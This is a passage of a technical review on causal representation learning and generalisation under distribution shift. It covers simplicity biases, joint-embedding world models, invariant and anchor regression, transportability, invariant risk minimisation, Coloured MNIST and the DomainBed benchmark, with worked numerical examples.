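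Simple tasks must also be more common than they would be by chance. If every function of z₁ and z₂ is equally likely to be a task, the gains and losses in the table cancel out. Suppose instead that one task in ten is a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂, while the others are arbitrary functions, which nearly always include the product. The average degree is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 with the true variables, and 2 with z₁ and z₁z₂. The only other alternative, ignoring sign and order, is z₂ and z₁z₂, which also averages 2. Given enough tasks, this small difference leads the network to the true variables. In general, the network provably recovers any number of such variables, up to sign and order, as the number of tasks goes to infinity.

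A network's architecture determines which functions are simple for it to compute. If an architecture made z₁z₂ easy to compute from z₁ and z₂, but made z₂ itself hard to compute, the same bias towards simplicity could select the wrong variables. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of architecture with networks of ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions and so extrapolate badly on curves such as x². Replacing half the units with ones that compute x or x² greatly improved extrapolation. The same change in a transformer reduced its errors in predicting the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions had almost no training error.

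They also prove that using the true latent variables can help outside the training data. Suppose a network trains only on cases where few of the latent variables equal −1, and is then tested on every combination. For certain tasks with answers of −1 or +1, the lowest-degree direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0. A solution that uses the true latent variables makes no errors. But the theorem applies only to tasks that are much simpler to express in the latent variables than in the raw data.

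None of this identifies causal links between the variables. A network that recovered X and Y from photographs of the coins would still not have learned which coin was set to match the other.

### Joint-embedding world models

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) derives a preference for simplicity from the training objective. It studies LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which is a type of network that predicts an internal code (an embedding) of related data instead of pixels. LeJEPA gives related views, such as nearby video frames, similar embeddings, while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings close to a standard Gaussian. Without the Gaussian requirement, the network could give everything the same embedding.

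Suppose each latent variable z has a standard Gaussian distribution and changes from one view to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible embedding is then the true latent variables, up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that the linear part of a learned feature has correlation ρ between views, the quadratic part ρ², the cubic part ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion makes the two embeddings less alike.

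They also prove a converse. Among worlds whose latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee this linear recovery. In simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian variables, recovery was almost perfect (R² above 0.999).

Klindt and colleagues used a simulated robot arm with two joints to test what happens when the assumptions fail. When they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process, the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the embedding. When the data came from the arm's goal-directed movements, the angles explained at most 50%. A linear readout could still recover each angle with an R² of about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames, but the embedding was no longer a simple rotation of the true state.

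Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the representation of the current state. The latent variables evolve independently, so there are no causal links between them, and Klindt and colleagues note that a network must still learn the effects of actions. The rotation also matters for interventions, because if a network's two learned variables are the sum and the difference of an object's position and brightness, changing either one alters both properties. *DSReg* (2026) therefore aims to recover each latent variable separately. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out another open problem, which is what happens when the embedding has far more dimensions than the world has latent variables.

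### Do the best predictors track the wrong variables?

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that prediction can actively lead networks away from causal structure. The central example has a "system" variable s and an "environment" variable e:

s_{t+1} = 0.05 s_t − 0.90 e_t + noise

e_{t+1} = 0.98 e_t + noise

An encoder compresses s and e into one number, their weighted sum, and predicts that number's next value. Liu treats s alone as the causal representation, which gives a squared error of 0.174. The best encoder mixes s and e almost equally and has an error of 0.074. Liu concludes that a better predictor can be a worse causal model, and that extra capacity won't fix this.

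The lower error is misleading because the loss isn't adjusted for scale. In this example, s and e tend to have opposite signs, so adding them nearly cancels both. From Liu's figures, the variance of the winning sum is about 0.074, roughly the same as its error, so its current value predicts almost nothing about its next one, whereas s predicts more than 92% of the variation in its own next value. The winning sum also gives slightly more weight to s than to e, although Liu's theorem requires the reverse.

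Dividing the error by the variance removes this problem. The best encoder then does favour the environment, giving e about 1.8 times as much weight as s. But this is hardly a failure to learn causes, because e is the main cause of the next value of s. An encoder limited to one number also has to discard some information, whereas a wider one could keep both variables.

Liu's experiments with neural networks don't support the claim either. Across 2,695 training runs, the encoders' average "causal fidelity" was 0.49, so they were about equally sensitive to s and e. In a second experiment, 55% of networks trained to predict both variables counted as dominated by the environment, against 24% of those trained to predict only s. But most of the differences in correlation were tiny. When Liu required the correlation with the environment to be at least 5% stronger, only one of the 51 networks in the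 first group qualified, and none of the 49 in the second.

The networks that predicted both variables also had 1.82 times as much error after Liu changed the environment, while the error of the others stayed the same. Part of the change doubled the standard deviation of the environment's noise, which makes e harder to predict. The noise variance of e rose from 0.04 to 0.16, while that of s stayed at 0.09. Even a perfect predictor's error would therefore have grown by a factor of (0.09 + 0.16) / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 1.92.

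A narrower worry is better supported. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) describes how predictive training favours whatever changes most slowly, even if it is irrelevant. If a network has to pick out a video's next frame from a set that includes frames from other videos, it can succeed by recognising the background and ignoring everything that moves. The background no longer helps when the wrong frames come from the same video.

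*H-JEPA* (2026) addresses a similar failure in joint-embedding models by also training the network to infer which action occurred between two observations. A fixed background contains no information about the action, so the network has to represent something the action changed.

### Which training data are enough?

The table shows what a network could in principle learn from different kinds of data, assuming it has found suitable variables. Training might still fail to find the right solution.

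| Training data | What a network could learn | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive recordings from one domain | Associations, plus causal effects under strong assumptions | Reversed causes and hidden common causes |
| Passive recordings from several domains | Which mechanisms stay the same and which change | Several mechanisms changing together |
| Records of people's actions and the results | The effects of those actions, if the records include whatever influenced both the choice and the result | Unrecorded reasons for acting, such as a siren |
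| Records of random actions and the results | The average effects of those actions | Actions that nobody tried |
| Text about experiments | Reported effects and methods of experimenting | False claims and missing conditions |

Random actions break the link between an action and its hidden causes. They can also keep a robot's movements closer to the random walks for which Klindt and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery.

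## Why would causal structure help when the data distribution shifts?

A model with the right causal structure, whether supplied by someone or learned from rich enough training data, has no accuracy advantage on familiar data, because a model that has learned only the associations can predict equally well there. Any benefit has to come in new domains, where only some of the mechanisms have changed.

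### The invariance argument

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so a rule for predicting temperature from altitude should work in both countries. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not, because it also depends on how many stations each country has at each altitude.

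The general argument concerns a target Y with the mechanism Y ← f(causal parents, noise), where the noise is independent of the parents. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, requires that a change of domain neither act on Y directly nor alter its mechanism. The distribution of Y given its causal parents is then the same in every domain, because it depends only on f and the noise, which stay the same. Bühlmann traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

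Everything else can change, including the values the parents take and how Y's effects depend on Y. A predictor that uses only Y's causal parents (a *causal predictor*) is unaffected by changes in how the effects depend on Y, but one that also uses the effects may fail.

### The best predictor in the worst case

Invariance leads to a guarantee about the worst case. Let 𝓕 be the set of all distributions that interventions on the features, but not on Y, could produce. For linear models, the causal coefficients are the solution to

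min over b of max over F in 𝓕 of E_F[(Y − bX)²]

If we choose the coefficients b and an adversary then chooses the domain F that maximises our mean squared error, the causal coefficients keep that error as small as possible. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version of this result for any set of features that predicts Y the same way in every domain.

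Suppose Y equals a function of its parents plus noise. The causal predictor's error consists only of that noise, so it is the same in every domain. The adversary can choose a domain where the other features contain no further information about Y. No predictor can beat the causal one there, so none can have a lower worst-case error. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that this argument needs only one such domain among the possibilities.

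The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- We have measured all of Y's causal parents, or at least the unmeasured ones are unrelated to the features we use.
- Y's mechanism, including its noise, is the same in the new domain.
- Whether a case enters the data does not depend on Y.
- We know the function f for the values that the parents take in the new domain.

Training data can show whether a set of features predicted Y the same way across past domains, but not whether it will in the next one. That has to be assumed, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee about unseen domains is possible without an assumption of this kind.

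### A worked example

Let X₁ be a person's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ the reading on a medical test:

Y = X₁ + e

X₂ = cY + n

X₁, e and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c describes how the test responds to the illness. It differs between laboratories and equals 1 in the training data.

The causal predictor is simply X₁. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever the value of c.

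In training, X₁ and X₂ are equally good estimates of Y, with independent errors, so the best predictor is their average, 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.5. In a laboratory with a different c, its error is

Y − 0.5 X₁ − 0.5 X₂ = 0.5(1 − c) X₁ + (1 − 0.5c) e − 0.5 n

The mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the three coefficients, which is (c² − 3c + 3)/2. The last column of the table shows 1/(1 + c²), the lowest error possible for someone who knows the new c.

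| c in the new domain | X₁ alone | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | Best possible with the new c |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The causal predictor does better only if c falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62, so the test can lose more than half its sensitivity before ignoring it improves predictions. Even at c = −1, where the test responds in the opposite direction, someone with enough labelled data from the new laboratory would predict better by using the test with its sign reversed than by ignoring it.

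Restricting a model to causal features therefore adds 0.5 to its error in domains like the training one, but it keeps the error from rising above 1 however the test changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common large shifts are. If c is 1 in most laboratories and −1 in the rest, the causal predictor has the lower average error only if c is −1 in more than one laboratory in six.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied average performance across new domains in a model of the same form, with c drawn at random for each domain. If c averages zero, ordinary training on the pooled data always does worse on average in new domains than the causal predictor. If c has some other average, the causal predictor does better only when c varies enough. For it to beat our predictor trained at c = 1, with c averaging 1 across new laboratories, the variance of c would have to exceed 1. Researchers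 have since used 16 real prediction tasks to examine how often real shifts are that large.

### Insurance against limited shifts

If we know that c can change only a little, guarding against every possible value leads to a larger worst-case error than necessary. Suppose c always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The predictor 0.8 X₁ + 0.4 X₂ then has a worst-case error of 0.8, compared with 0.875 for the predictor that was best in training and 1 for the causal one. It still uses the test, but gives it less weight than the predictor that was best in training. If c could be as low as 0, however, no predictor that uses the test would have a lower worst-case error than the causal one.

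Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a general method for finding such compromises in linear models. It requires an *anchor*, a variable that helps explain why the training data vary, such as the time period or the experimental batch, and that nothing else in the model affects. The method splits each prediction error into a part r_A that is predictable from the anchor and a remainder r, then chooses the coefficients that minimise

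E[r²] + γ E[r_A²]

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between batches. As γ grows without limit, the coefficients approach the causal ones, provided the anchor affects Y only through the features and is unrelated to hidden causes.

By the main theorem, the quantity above equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, with squared size at most γ times that of the shifts in training. The choice of γ therefore determines how large a shift the method protects against.

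Their example has a hidden cause H that affects both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. In the new domain, a fixed shift replaces A. Ordinary least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.67, which is above the causal value of 1 because a high X is also a sign of a high H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The equations imply these mean squared errors:

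| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal coefficient beats least squares once the shift exceeds 2, but beats anchor regression only when it exceeds about 3.5.

How well a compromise works depends on how accurately we estimate the possible shifts. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the real shifts lie within the set we planned for, the predictor with the best worst-case performance over that set does at least as well in the worst case as the causal predictor. If the shifts lie outside that set, the compromise can do worse than the causal predictor. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends the approach to more general changes in the noise, and shows that protecting against unlimited shifts leads to the causal coefficients only under further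 conditions.

### Changing few mechanisms at once

So far, the predictor has had to work in the new domain without further training. Causal structure might also help a model adapt through further training, if only a small part of the model needs to change.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls this idea the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis. It holds that a small change in the distribution usually affects only some of the factors P(v_i | pa_i) in the causal model. If we split the same distribution into non-causal factors, one physical change may alter most of them, just as bending the coin X altered both P(Y) and P(X | Y).

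*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) proposed a training signal that favours whichever causal structure adapts fastest to new data. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, worked out when a causal model adapts faster. Suppose X causes Y and each can take K values. If only P(X) changes, a model that stores P(X) and P(Y | X) has K numbers to update, while one that stores P(Y) and P(X | Y) has K² + K. They proved that the squared distance between the old and new parameters is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one, and their simulations confirmed that a larger distance generally means slower learning.

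The causal model can lose its advantage when the shift acts on the effect. If an intervention sets Y regardless of X, the causal model must change its prediction of Y for every value of X, and the reversed model sometimes needs a smaller change. In simulations with K = 20, the reversed model adapted faster to such shifts when the mechanisms were randomly generated in one common way. The causal model was still faster on average over a balanced mix of shifts in X and Y.

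Other researchers treat sparse shifts as an assumption. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses it to recover causal graphs from several domains, and *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a statistical model for social surveys. The assumption is plausible when one thing changes, such as a hospital's scanner, but less so for a move to another country, where the patients, the equipment and the doctors' habits may all differ.

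A mechanism can also be useful in a new place in the causal graph. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃. In the training domain Y is X₁ − X₂, and in the new domain it is X₃ − X₂, both modulo ten and with occasional errors. No subset of the digits predicts Y in the same way in both domains, so a search for stable features would find nothing. But someone who knows Y's parents in each domain can learn subtraction in the first and apply it to the right digits in the second without new data.

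They also show that learned mechanisms can be chained together. For example, maximum, minimum and subtraction are enough to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. In their experiment, a system that combined such learned mechanisms was nearly as accurate as possible.

### Which quantities carry over?

Causal predictors are one answer to the broader question of which results from one domain also hold in another, given what differs between them. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) answer it with a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra arrow pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the domains. A variable with no extra arrow has the same mechanism in both.

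Suppose researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment X in Los Angeles and want to know its effect on an outcome Y in New York, where they can only observe people. They notice that a third variable Z has a different distribution in the two cities. What they should do depends on what Z is and why it differs.

| What Z is | What differs between the cities | How to estimate the effect in New York |
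|---|---|---|
| Age | The age distribution | Average the age-specific effects, using New York's ages |
| Language skill, a sign of unrecorded age | How skill depends on age | Use the Los Angeles result unchanged |
| A biomarker through which the treatment partly works | How the biomarker responds to treatment | Average the results at each biomarker level, using the levels seen in treated New Yorkers |

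In the first case the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. If the treatment cures 10% of younger and 30% of older patients, and Los Angeles has 20% older patients, the cure rate there is 14%. In New York, with 50% older patients, it would be 20%.

We can't tell from the data alone whether we are in the first case or the second; we also need to know why the cities differ. If Z is language skill and the cities differ in age, using the Los Angeles result unchanged would be wrong, although the records might look the same.

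Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect *transportable* if the available data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. They give algebraic rules for deriving the right formula. If the rules can't produce one for an average causal effect, none exists without further assumptions. If every variable has an extra arrow, the experiment in Los Angeles gives no information about the effect in New York.

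In the toxin example, an extra arrow pointing to X₂ means that the test may respond differently in the new domain. P(Y | X₁) then carries over, but P(Y | X₁, X₂) does not. If the arrow points to X₁ instead, only people's exposure has changed and both distributions carry over, so dropping the test would discard useful information. Causal knowledge therefore supports using only the parents under some shifts and every feature under others.

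### Bounds when exact transfer is impossible

The causal diagram and the data often don't determine how well a predictor will do in a new domain. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the highest error compatible with both.

For variables with finitely many values, the calculation is an optimisation problem. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, Y can respond to X in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. We can replace Y's unknown noise with probabilities for these four responses. A program then searches for the probabilities that maximise the predictor's error in the new domain while reproducing the training data and keeping each shared mechanism the same. In one example, a classifier with errors of about 11% and 6% in two training domains had a worst-case error of 18% in the new domain. For larger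 problems, the method represents the mechanisms with neural networks.

Another of their examples shows why the causal predictor is not always the best choice. Y depends on ten recorded causes and one unrecorded influence. A feature W tracks the unrecorded influence closely in training but not in the new domain. Another feature, Z, is an effect of Y and usually has the same value.

| Features used | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in the new domain |
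|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is perfectly stable, but Z is far more accurate because its mechanism doesn't change. The worst-case error is about 5% for Z and about 90% for the causes and W together. This doesn't contradict the minimax result, which assumes that interventions can change any feature, including Z, because here the diagram rules out a change in Z's mechanism. However, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using only some of the stable features can sometimes give a lower worst-case error than using all of them.

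Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. If the link between colour and label could change arbitrarily, ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for stable features without a graph, had an error of about 65%. Their method, which trains against the worst domains it can construct, had an error of about 25%, the lowest possible. The comparison is uneven because their method received the selection diagram, which identified colour as the thing that might change.

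### When causal knowledge does not help

*The target's mechanism changes.* Suppose the toxin's effect is reversed in a new domain, so that Y = −X₁ + e, while the test works as before. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5. The average of X₁ and X₂ has an error of only 1.5, and a predictor that uses only the test, (2/3)X₂, has an error of 0.67 both before and after the change. When a disease starts to arise in a new way, symptoms can be a more reliable guide than causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that if nothing is known about how Y's mechanism has changed, data from the old domain no longer help to learn the new mechanism, and accuracy depends on how many labelled examples the new domain provides.

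*Selection differs.* If the coin data leave out the cases where X and Y are both 0, a causal predictor trained on the remaining cases will predict Y = 1 when X = 0. In the full population, that prediction is wrong in 90% of cases with X = 0, although no mechanism has changed.

Selection and a hidden common cause can also require different remedies. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a program that predicts from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful. The program should ignore whether the review is positive. If positive reviews get more votes only because book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more generously, the predictions should be independent of sentiment. If the link comes only from which reviews entered the dataset, the predictions should be independent of sentiment among reviews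 with the same number of votes. Imposing the wrong condition may fail to remove the spurious correlation or may discard useful information.

*Important causes are unmeasured.* In the anchor regression example, suppose the new domain shifts the hidden cause H by 1 and leaves the mechanism for X unchanged. The causal coefficient's error rises from 5 to 9, while the least-squares error rises only from 3.2 to 5. The least-squares coefficient partly corrects for H because it also reflects the positive correlation between X and H. In a similar model, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal coefficient did worse than least squares for every size of shift in H.

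Sometimes each domain records different causes. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, describe a hospital laboratory that records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and diseases, and a research laboratory that records blood tests and genes but not diseases. They prove that making the two laboratories' predictions agree on the shared blood tests doesn't determine how the research laboratory should predict disease. Under stronger assumptions, such as independent causes and additive noise, the hospital's prediction errors contain some information about the missing genes, because the errors vary more where the genes matter more.

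A causal graph doesn't specify the shape of the function relating a cause to its effect, so it isn't enough to predict outcomes for inputs outside the training range. For example, if every station in the data is below 3,000 metres, we can't predict the temperature at 8,000 metres just from knowing that altitude affects temperature. Christiansen and colleagues show that this kind of extrapolation requires strong assumptions about the function's shape, such as that it continues in a straight line.

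## Can training across several environments find the stable features?

Predicting from causes alone protects against some shifts, but it requires knowing which features are causes. The relation between a target and its full set of causes should be the same in every environment, so researchers without a causal graph can look for features whose relation to the target stays the same across all the training environments.

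### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure. The procedure fits a regression on every possible set of features, including the empty set, and tests whether the coefficients and error distribution are the same in all environments. It keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes.

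In the toxin example, exposure X₁ causes illness Y, and a medical test gives the reading X₂ = cY + n. Suppose that c = 1 in laboratory A and c = 2 in laboratory B, and that exposure has a variance of 1 among A's patients and 4 among B's.

| Features used | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (Y has variance 2) | None (Y has variance 5) | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
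| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.48 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | No |

Only X₁ passes, so the procedure correctly returns X₁. If exposure had the same distribution in both laboratories, Y would too, and the empty set would also pass. The two accepted sets would then share no features, so the procedure would return nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the features common to all accepted sets must be among the true causes. This guarantee holds even if we don't know which variables the environments changed, provided that no environment changed the mechanism that produces Y.

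Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains with one gene deleted. They could check eight of the predicted causal links against deletions they had held back, and six were right. Random guesses would be right about 9% of the time, and rival methods got one or two of their top eight right.

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so 30 features give about a billion sets. For the yeast data, the researchers first narrowed the candidates to ten per gene. The method also needs features that are individually meaningful, unlike the pixels of an image.

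### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version for neural networks, which have to learn their own features. Its motivating example is a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows is strong but unstable, and a network could learn to ignore it.

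They split the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

If the features include the background, the best classifier for the second set of photographs should give the background more weight than the best classifier for the first. No single classifier is then best for both sets, so the constraint rules these features out.

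The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ produce the whole prediction, multiply it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment. If the derivative is zero in every environment, and the error is a convex function of w, then w = 1 is the best multiplier in all of them. λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

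In the toxin example, ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) on the pooled data from both laboratories gives 0.31 X₁ + 0.38 X₂. We could reduce its error in laboratory A by multiplying its predictions by 1.39, and in B by multiplying them by 0.94. The derivatives are −0.6 in A and 0.6 in B, so the penalty, which is the derivative squared, is 0.36 in each laboratory. For the causal predictor, X₁, both derivatives are zero.

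### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of the method uses handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that classified every image by its digit alone would score 75%. They then coloured the images red or green, with one colour for each label. The colour matched the final label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

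| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the digit predicts it with 75% accuracy in both. Ordinary training favours colour because it is the better predictor in both environments. The penalty discourages reliance on colour because its accuracy changes between them.

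David Krueger and colleagues proposed an alternative, risk extrapolation, in 2020. It penalises differences in average error between environments, to prepare the network for larger shifts in the same direction. This suits Coloured MNIST, but it can penalise even the causal predictor if the target is noisier in some environments than others.

### Too few environments

Like the causal predictor, −0.44 X₁ + 0.62 X₂ has zero derivatives, and so zero penalty, in both laboratories. Its average error is lower (0.91 rather than 1), so invariant risk minimisation would select it instead. In a new laboratory with c = −1 and the same exposure as A, its error is 7.2, compared with 3.2 for ordinary training and 1 for the causal predictor. Testing sets of features avoids this problem because it fits the best regression on each set, whereas invariant risk minimisation can first combine the features into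 a single number that happens to look stable.

More environments can close this gap. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant everywhere if there are more than

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (how many independent quantities it keeps). With two inputs and one blended feature, that means more than three. This is sometimes more than necessary, as a third laboratory with c = 3 would already rule out our bad predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

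Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimisation needs in one classification problem. In their model, the label has the same relationship to the stable features in every environment, but its relationship to the d_e unstable features varies. When the data are a linear function of these features, the method finds the best stable predictor if there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its best solution uses unstable features.

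The method can select unstable features if some weighted sum of them has the same optimal classifier in every environment. This condition gives one linear equation per environment in the d_e weights, and the equations generally have a solution unless there are more environments than weights. A predictor that uses only unstable features can even have a lower training error than the best stable predictor.

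The threshold is specific to that model. In the toxin example, which predicts a quantity, two laboratories weren't enough even for one unstable feature. But the general lesson is discouraging for images, because they may contain hundreds of unstable features and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

### Predictors that only look invariant

Nonlinear networks can fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs resembling the training data, and every feature for all other inputs. Its penalty is almost zero because it uses only stable features on nearly all the training data. With 1,000 unstable features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training example in a trillion. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like an ordinary network on nearly every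 input, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough.

They show that penalties on differences in error between environments, as in risk extrapolation, have the same weakness. But they prove only that such a predictor exists and scores nearly perfectly on the training objective, not that training would find it.

A large network can also keep the penalty small by fitting its training data very closely. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training error is at most δ, then the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the derivative can change. A network that memorises every training image has almost no error and therefore almost no penalty, whatever features it uses.

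Their repair squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative values can't cancel out. It then gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty. With two environments, it might use twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one, as if there were a third environment worse than both. They report consistent gains over other versions of invariant risk minimisation on simulated data and four image datasets. But the repair doesn't solve the memorisation problem, because the same kind of bound applies to each example, so the new penalty also vanishes when every example has almost no error.

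### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, July 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test of nine training methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, trained 45,900 networks, holding out one domain of each dataset at a time and training on the rest.

They also compared three rules for choosing settings such as λ. The first picks the network that does best on held-back data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third uses data from the test domain itself, which would not be available in practice. The table gives average accuracy and also shows Coloured MNIST separately.

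| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Best of the nine | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning.

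On Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimisation was clearly better only when it was tuned on the test domain. Tuning on the training domains favours a network that uses colour, because such a network does better there. Leaving out one training domain for tuning doesn't solve the problem, because there are only two, and a penalty on instability needs more than one domain for comparison.

The results on the other six datasets are less informative than they seem. Those domains differ mostly in image style, such as photographs and cartoons, while the link between image and label probably stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves suggested that ordinary training should do well when people label the inputs, since people usually apply the same judgement in every environment. A method for removing unstable shortcuts can't help much if the training data contain none.

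In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation. To succeed everywhere, a network must at least do as well as possible in every training domain and keep all the information about the stable features. They argue that a method may discard some of this information when it tries to enforce invariance. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by their heads alone, which is enough in training but fails when a fence hides the head. Averaging several networks makes it more likely that some use the head and others the legs, which may be why ensembles have improved on ordinary training more than invariance methods have.

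### Diversity, sample size and computing time

The number of environments matters less than how much they differ, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They measure diversity by γ, the largest difference between environments in the average value of an unstable feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal the stable features. Otherwise, in a linear model with Gaussian data, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

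k(d − k) / (E γ²)

where d is the total number of dimensions, k the number of stable ones, and E the number of environments. Doubling the differences between environments therefore helps as much as having four times as many of them.

The formula works only if the environments differ along every unstable direction. The averages of E environments can differ in at most E − 1 independent directions, so this again requires more environments than unstable features. A few hospitals, even very different ones, are enough only if shortcuts can arise in only a few ways.

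Zhou and colleagues also show that finding the stable features may be impractical even with enough data. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find the one stable direction from a reasonable number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can find it, even approximately. This assumes that a related problem, finding a hidden pattern that involves only a few variables, is itself hard. The result concerns specially built worst cases, so it doesn't show that typical datasets are this difficult.

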